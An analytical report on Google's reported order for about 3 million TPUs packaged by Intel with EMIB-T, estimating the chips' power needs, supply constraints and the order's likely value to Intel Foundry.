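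Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said that TPU 8i, which Broadcom had started to ship, "is comparable, if not surpasses" Vera Rubin, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. That can't be true of peak arithmetic speed per chip, though it might be true of cost or of some workloads. Most press reports attribute TPU 8i to MediaTek, but Tan's remark supports Kuo and Counterpoint, who say MediaTek worked on TPU 8t. If they are right, TPU 8t may be the better guide to Humufish, and 3 million chips would have about 25 percent more computing power but 25 percent less memory than an estimate based on TPU 8i.

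The world's total capacity is harder to estimate. DIGITIMES expects companies to ship 26 million high-end AI accelerators in 2027, after about 16 million in 2026. Intel's 3 million TPUs would add about 7 percent to the two-year total. Epoch AI estimates that Google already had more AI computing power than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon at the end of 2025.

### How much electricity would the chips need?

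At 1 kilowatt each, 3 million TPUs would need 3 gigawatts, not counting cooling, which is about the output of three large nuclear reactors. They would use 26 terawatt-hours in a year of running at full power.

The figure of 1 kilowatt per chip is an assumption, but a company statement supports it as a minimum. Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services*, an October 2025 announcement by the developer of the Claude models, links up to one million TPUs with "well over a gigawatt" of capacity. 金融界's *AI推理时代，TPU需求炸裂式扩张* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley linked a possible order for a million TPUs to about $35 billion and raised its assumed price for TPU systems to $27 billion per gigawatt. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 1.3 gigawatts for the million TPUs, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip.

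Any estimate of the TPUs' power use has to include each chip's share of the electricity used by the rest of the server. Nvidia's H100 is rated at 700 watts in Epoch AI's chip data, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes 1,500 watts per installed chip in one example, because processors, networking and power conversion also use electricity. A ninth-generation TPU with four compute dies could therefore need 2 kilowatts or more.

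| Power per chip | 3 million chips | With 10 percent more for cooling | 12 to 15 million chips, before cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 kW | 3.0 GW | 3.3 GW | 12 to 15 GW |
| 1.3 kW | 3.9 GW | 4.3 GW | 16 to 20 GW |
| 2.0 kW | 6.0 GW | 6.6 GW | 24 to 30 GW |

### Who would use them?

On Alphabet's July earnings call, management said TPUs went mainly to Google's own frontier AI development and that it then balanced other internal needs against outside demand, according to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Search, YouTube and Google Cloud share the remaining TPUs.

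Alphabet is spending enough to buy chips on this scale. Its capital expenditure was $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). To meet its 2026 plan of $195 billion to $205 billion, it would have to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter. Its operations no longer bring in enough cash to cover this, so it raised $28.7 billion from new notes and $12.4 billion from new shares in the third quarter. It also has $1.08 trillion of commitments extending past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

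These figures allow a rough check on Fubon's forecast. Morgan Stanley assumes a 30 percent gross margin on TPU systems, so a million TPUs that sell for $35 billion would cost Google about $24.5 billion. At that cost, 12 to 15 million TPUs would come to $294 billion to $368 billion. Alphabet spent about 60 percent of its capital expenditure on servers in the second quarter. At that share, it would spend around $120 billion on servers in 2026. Google's server spending would have to reach two and a half to three times that level by 2028, unless customers paid for many of the chips. Alphabet's capital expenditure has been doubling each year, so this is possible, but only if investors keep financing the growth.

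Customers may well pay for a large part of these TPUs. Alphabet began to record revenue from selling complete TPU systems in the second quarter of 2026, and Duprey reports that Alphabet expects most of the revenue from its existing agreements in 2027. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* quotes Morgan Stanley's forecast that Google will sell 3.2 gigawatts of TPU systems in 2027 and 4.2 gigawatts in 2028. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the 2028 figure is about 3.2 million TPUs, slightly more than Intel's reported order. Morgan Stanley expects these sales to bring in $108 billion in 2028, and EconoTimes' *Evercore Sees Google TPU Sales Reaching $113 Billion in 2028* (2026) gives a similar estimate from another investment bank.

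Anthropic is the largest outside customer with published commitments. Besides the million TPUs it announced in 2025, it will get about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity through Broadcom from 2027, according to a Broadcom filing quoted in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* says this is in addition to the capacity due in 2026. At 1.0 to 1.3 kilowatts per chip, 3.5 gigawatts would be 2.7 to 3.5 million chips. Since this capacity comes through Broadcom, most of the chips are probably Broadcom's own TPUs, and the agreement doesn't show who will use the TPUs Intel packages.

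*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must also pay Google at least $121.3 billion whether or not it uses the computing capacity. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026), citing a later version of the filing, reports that Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations to all suppliers total $900.9 billion, about half due before the end of 2030.

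Google's income from Anthropic is therefore fairly safe as long as Anthropic can pay. But Anthropic's customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). A company short of money can cut research more easily than the service its customers pay for, so some of this demand could disappear quickly once the minimum commitments end.

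There is less evidence about Meta. SemiAnalysis named it as a big TPU customer in 2025. The firm had reported Anthropic's demand for at least a million TPUs before the companies announced it, which makes its claim about Meta more credible.

### Would wafers, memory or electricity run out first?

Future TPUs could each need more wafer area than earlier ones, so wafer supply could limit production more. Fubon expects each TPU to have four compute dies. If those dies were the size of Ironwood's, 3 million TPUs would need at least 120,000 wafers, twice as many as with two dies each, and 12 to 15 million would need 480,000 to 600,000. Fubon concludes that TSMC alone probably can't meet Google's target and that "Intel's supply is a must by 2028". That follows only if packaging is scarcer than wafers. Otherwise, Google would also need Intel or Samsung to fabricate dies.

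Google also can't move dies freely between the two packaging companies, because EMIB-T and CoWoS-L are incompatible, as Tom's Hardware notes. If Intel had too few substrates one month, TSMC couldn't simply package the waiting dies.

Memory is at least as likely to run short. At eight HBM stacks per chip, 3 million TPUs would need 24 million stacks, and 12 to 15 million TPUs would need 96 to 120 million stacks. KGI expects the general memory shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026. DIGITIMES reports that Nvidia is considering versions of its Rubin Ultra chip with less HBM, which suggests even the largest buyer doubts it can get enough. Google could also put less memory in each TPU, but chips for inference would lose much of their value.

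DIGITIMES lists several other parts that may limit shipments, including circuit boards, substrates and T-glass, a glass cloth that keeps substrates from expanding too much when heated. A shortage of T-glass would affect Intel in particular, because EMIB-T depends on large, complicated substrates. EconoTimes reports that TrendForce considers substrate yield a risk to the volume and cost of TPU v9.

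Electricity matters more for Google's total than for Intel's share of it. Intel's share would need three or four gigawatts spread over many sites, some of them belonging to customers, which is manageable for companies that already plan in gigawatts. Fubon's 12 to 15 million TPUs would need 12 to 20 gigawatts in a single year, and new power lines and generators often take longer to build than chips do. Google is already short of capacity. Management said in July that it was temporarily using outside providers such as SpaceX to serve large customers, though this could reflect a lack of chips as much as power.

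For the 3 million TPUs, memory, substrates and wafers are therefore likely to run short before electricity does. If Google's suppliers overcame those shortages and delivered 12 million or more, some of the chips could go unused until a data centre had enough power to run them.

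## What is the order worth to Intel?

At $300 to $1,000 per package, 3 million TPUs would bring Intel $0.9 billion to $3 billion, most of it in 2028. That is a lot for Intel's packaging business but not for Intel as a whole. Neither Google nor Intel has disclosed a price, so this range is based on analysts' estimates.

The lower price is based on Bernstein's estimate that EMIB costs a few hundred dollars per chip, and the higher price is based on its estimate for CoWoS on a large processor. Intel could charge nearly as much as TSMC while CoWoS is scarce. But Google would be taking a risk on a new technology and buying in bulk, and both are good reasons to expect a discount.

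| Price per package | Revenue from 3 million | Share of Intel's 2025 revenue | Compared with a year of outside foundry sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $0.9 billion | 1.7% | About the same |
| $600 | $1.8 billion | 3.4% | 1.9 times |
| $1,000 | $3.0 billion | 5.7% | 3.2 times |

The third column uses Intel's reported 2025 revenue of $52.9 billion. The last column uses twice the $467 million that Intel's manufacturing division, Intel Foundry, earned from outside customers in the first half of 2026, to approximate a full year.

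Intel's revenue also depends on who buys the substrates, which are an expensive part of an EMIB-T package. MediaTek has said it coordinates substrate supply for its AI chips. If MediaTek or Google paid for the substrates directly, Intel would be selling only bridges and assembly, and its revenue would be more likely to fall at the lower end of the range.

### Packaging compared with chipmaking

Intel would earn much more if it also made the compute dies. If each TPU has four of them, as Fubon expects, and a $25,000 wafer yields 50 good dies, the wafers for 3 million TPUs would cost $6 billion, two to seven times as much as the packaging. With only two dies per TPU, they would cost $3 billion.

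Fabrication would also help Intel fill its factories much more than packaging would. A chip factory costs almost as much to run half empty as full, so every extra wafer lowers the average cost per wafer. Packaging TPUs would require Intel's factories to make only the bridges, perhaps 30,000 wafers of fairly simple silicon.

Many headlines nevertheless described the order as chipmaking, including OODA Loop's *Alphabet taps Intel to make three million in-house chips* and HotHardware's *Intel Foundry Challenges TSMC Dominance With Massive Google AI Chip Order*. The HotHardware article, however, explains that Google chose Intel after evaluating its packaging.

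An investor who believed the headlines could have overestimated the order's value to Intel many times over. MediaTek appears to earn $5,000 to $6,250 for each AI chip it sells. At those prices, 3 million chips would be worth $15 billion to $19 billion, at least five times the most Intel is likely to earn from packaging them.

### The share price on June 8

Intel's shares rose more than 9 percent in early trading on the day of The Information's report, according to OODA Loop. Quartz reports a rise of more than 13 percent but doesn't give a time of day. Both figures could be right if the shares kept climbing after the market opened. Neither outlet says its figure is the closing one.

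Either rise was far larger than the order alone could justify. The shares had already gained nearly 169 percent in 2026. If they began the year near their October 2025 price of $38, they were worth about $100 each by June, which would value Intel's 5 billion shares at about $500 billion. A 13 percent rise would have added around $65 billion to Intel's value, more than 20 times the highest estimate of the order's revenue.

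That doesn't prove that investors mistook packaging for chipmaking. The same article reported that Nvidia was testing Intel's technology, and investors may have been betting on later orders from Nvidia and others. Some probably did misread the news, but we can't tell from the share price how many did and how many understood it and were optimistic.

Later results moved the shares at least as much. They fell about 16 percent in after-hours trading on October 29, according to *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record* (Martin, 2026). Intel had forecast fourth-quarter earnings of 25 cents a share, 19 cents below analysts' average estimate, and warned that the PC market would stay weak into 2027.

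### Intel Foundry's losses

Intel Foundry makes and packages chips, mostly for Intel's own product divisions, which pay it as if they were customers. Its reported revenue is therefore a poor measure of how much work it has won from other companies.

| Period | Foundry revenue | Operating loss | Revenue from outside customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $17.8 billion | $10.3 billion | $53 million in the first half |
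| First quarter of 2026 | $5.4 billion | $2.4 billion | $174 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $5.8 billion | $2.1 billion | $293 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $1.9 billion | About $400 million (estimate) |

The figures for 2025 and the first quarter come mainly from Tom's Hardware, and those for the second quarter from *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (Tan and Zinsner, 2026), the prepared remarks of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, and its chief financial officer, David Zinsner. *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the third-quarter revenue, and *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026) gives the foundry's loss.

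The $400 million is an estimate from Intel's accounts. When Intel adds up its divisions' sales, it subtracts the sales they make to each other. *Intel's Q3'26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026) puts this deduction at $6.3 billion, which leaves about $400 million of the foundry's $6.7 billion. The same method gives about $300 million for the second quarter, close to the $293 million that Intel reported. Because the inputs are rounded, the third-quarter figure could be between $300 million and $500 million.

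Outside revenue has grown quickly. *Intel Posts Results, Losses Mount For Foundry Unit* (LaPedus, 2026) quotes a filing that puts it at only $22 million in the second quarter of 2025. But part of the increase may come from a change in accounting. In September 2025, Intel sold 51 percent of Altera, its programmable-chip subsidiary, and stopped including Altera in its accounts. Any work that Intel Foundry has done for Altera since then would count as outside revenue, even if the work hasn't changed.

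The losses are shrinking mainly because Intel is making its own chips more efficiently. Zinsner attributed the second-quarter improvement of $348 million to better yields, faster production and larger volumes. Outside revenue rose by $119 million in the same quarter, which would explain only about a third of the improvement even if it were all profit.

Google's order would reduce Intel Foundry's losses a little further. If Intel kept 40 percent of the revenue after production costs, a fairly generous assumption, Intel would make $0.36 billion to $1.2 billion. The foundry loses $7.6 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, so the order would cover 5 to 16 percent of that. LaPedus calculates that the foundry lost $28 billion between the start of 2024 and the middle of 2026.

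### What management has said about packaging

In March 2026, Zinsner told a Morgan Stanley conference that Intel was close to signing packaging deals worth "billions per year in terms of revenue", according to Tom's Hardware. He had previously estimated the possible business at hundreds of millions. Google's order may be one of these deals, since reports of its talks with Intel appeared the following month. Adding the order's value to Zinsner's figure could therefore count it twice.

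Google's order alone would bring Intel "billions per year" only if Intel charged at least $667 per package and delivered all 3 million in one year. At a lower price, Intel would need other large customers to meet Zinsner's prediction.

Intel's later statements were positive but less specific. On the April earnings call, management said its backlog of unfilled packaging orders had grown further, according to AllMind's *INTC Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). In July, Tan said the EMIB-T backlog was growing and that Intel was preparing for customers to increase production in 2027. Zinsner listed advanced packaging among several "multibillion-dollar annual revenue opportunities" that he expected "in the not-too-distant future".

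None of these statements gives the size of the backlog. In July, Zinsner spoke of "opportunities", a weaker word than "deals", but he was talking about four businesses at once and may not have meant to lower expectations for packaging. In those remarks, Tan mentioned Google only when discussing an agreement for Intel's staff to use Google Cloud's AI.

The 2027 date is before MediaTek's second AI chip is due in volume, in early 2028. Tan may have meant the first Humufish production at the end of 2027, or a different customer whose chip will be ready sooner. If another customer comes first, Intel would have outside revenue from EMIB-T and some production experience before it packages many TPUs.

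### Could packaging lead to chipmaking?

Packaging would be worth much more to Intel if it persuaded customers to have Intel make their dies too. A company that packages its chips at Intel learns how reliable Intel is as a supplier, and its engineers get used to working with Intel's. But the company learns little about Intel's transistors, and moving a die from TSMC to Intel means redoing much of the physical design.

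Nvidia is the most important potential customer. The Information reported that Nvidia was evaluating Intel for a processor that joins four GPU dies, but had not placed an order. Tom's Hardware links the design to Feynman, the generation of Nvidia chips due in 2028. TrendForce relays a report that Nvidia has also begun testing 18A, Intel's most advanced process in volume production, through multi-project wafers. Several companies put small test designs on such a wafer and split the cost. Nvidia can easily afford such a test without firmly intending to use the process.

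According to a January DIGITIMES report cited by HotHardware, TSMC would keep making Feynman's main GPU die, while Intel would make part of the input/output die and package up to 25 percent of the chips. Neither company has confirmed this. If all 12.4 million GPUs that Fubon expects Nvidia to ship in 2028 were Feynman chips, a quarter would be 3.1 million, about as many as Google reportedly ordered. The real number would be lower, because Nvidia will still be selling older chips that year.

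Microsoft is a stronger case because it has announced its plans. Microsoft and Intel published a long-term agreement on November 18 (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft will use EMIB for chips it designs for its Azure cloud service, and the agreement also secures several years of Intel's Xeon server processors, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft, Intel boost partnership to advance Azure infrastructure*. Google has made no comparable public statement about Intel's packaging.

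Microsoft and Intel disclosed no contract value or quantity, according to 金融界's *微软与英特尔达成长期合作，Azure自研芯片将采用EMIB封装* (2026). The article also says that TSMC fabricated and packaged Microsoft's first two Maia AI chips and makes the compute dies of the latest one, Maia 300. If Microsoft keeps TSMC for the compute dies and moves only the packaging to Intel, it will divide the work as Google reportedly plans to.

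Intel's best-known chipmaking customers don't seem to have started with packaging. Tesla was named as the first major customer for 14A, the process that follows 18A, in a Reuters report cited by TrendForce. The chips are for Terafab, a computing centre that Elon Musk plans to build in Austin. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Intel had reached a preliminary agreement to make some chips for Apple devices, according to Quartz. John Vinh, a KeyBanc Capital Markets analyst quoted by LaPedus, believes these are low-end processors for MacBooks and iPads, made on both 18A and 14A.

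These orders suggest that Intel can win chipmaking work, but not that packaging helps it do so. They will also take time to produce revenue. Intel doesn't plan high-volume production on 14A until 2028, and Blackwood notes that Intel named no new high-volume customer for 14A in its third-quarter release.

Vinh's full list of Intel's customers also includes AMD, Nvidia, Marvell, Microsoft, the memory maker Micron and OpenAI. LaPedus notes that it is unclear whether these companies want chipmaking, packaging or both. He separately lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as EMIB-T customers. Microsoft's November announcement gives Vinh's list some support, but his inclusion of Nvidia goes well beyond the evaluation that The Information described about a month earlier.

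### The US government's stake

The US government agreed in 2025 to take nearly 10 percent of Intel at $20.47 a share, according to the Arizona Technology Council. The government therefore gains when Intel wins customers, and American technology companies may see some political advantage in buying from Intel. But Tom's Hardware, Quartz and TrendForce didn't give the stake as a reason when they reported Google's order, and TSMC's shortage is enough to explain it.

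The government's shares greatly affect Intel's reported profits. Intel holds some of them in escrow and releases them to the Commerce Department as it carries out a government chip programme. When the share price rises, Intel records a loss on these escrowed shares. That loss was $13.6 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Intel (2026), and made up most of the company's $15.1 billion net loss for the period. A rally like the one on June 8 therefore worsens Intel's reported results without affecting its factories' performance.

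### Reasons for doubt

The revenue estimate assumes that Intel delivers all 3 million packages, which may depend on its substrate suppliers. In July, Vinh put EMIB-T's yield at 98 percent, above the 90 percent Kuo had reported in May. But he said substrate yields were only 60 to 70 percent and were limiting supply. At 65 percent, suppliers would have to start about 4.6 million substrates to get 3 million good ones. If Intel has to pay for the defective ones, the order will be less profitable.

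Failed packages could be a bigger expense. A 90 percent packaging yield might waste $3.3 billion of parts, which is more than Intel could expect to earn from the whole order. Google would probably have to accept much of this risk for the order to make sense for Intel, but the terms are not public.

Intel may not be able to keep its prices high for long either. TSMC said in August that it was close to meeting demand for CoWoS, and it is reportedly developing its own version of EMIB. If both efforts succeed, Google could ask for a much lower price on its next order. Intel would then have spent heavily on EMIB-T capacity and earned good margins on perhaps one generation of TPUs, unless customers such as Microsoft had filled the production lines by then.
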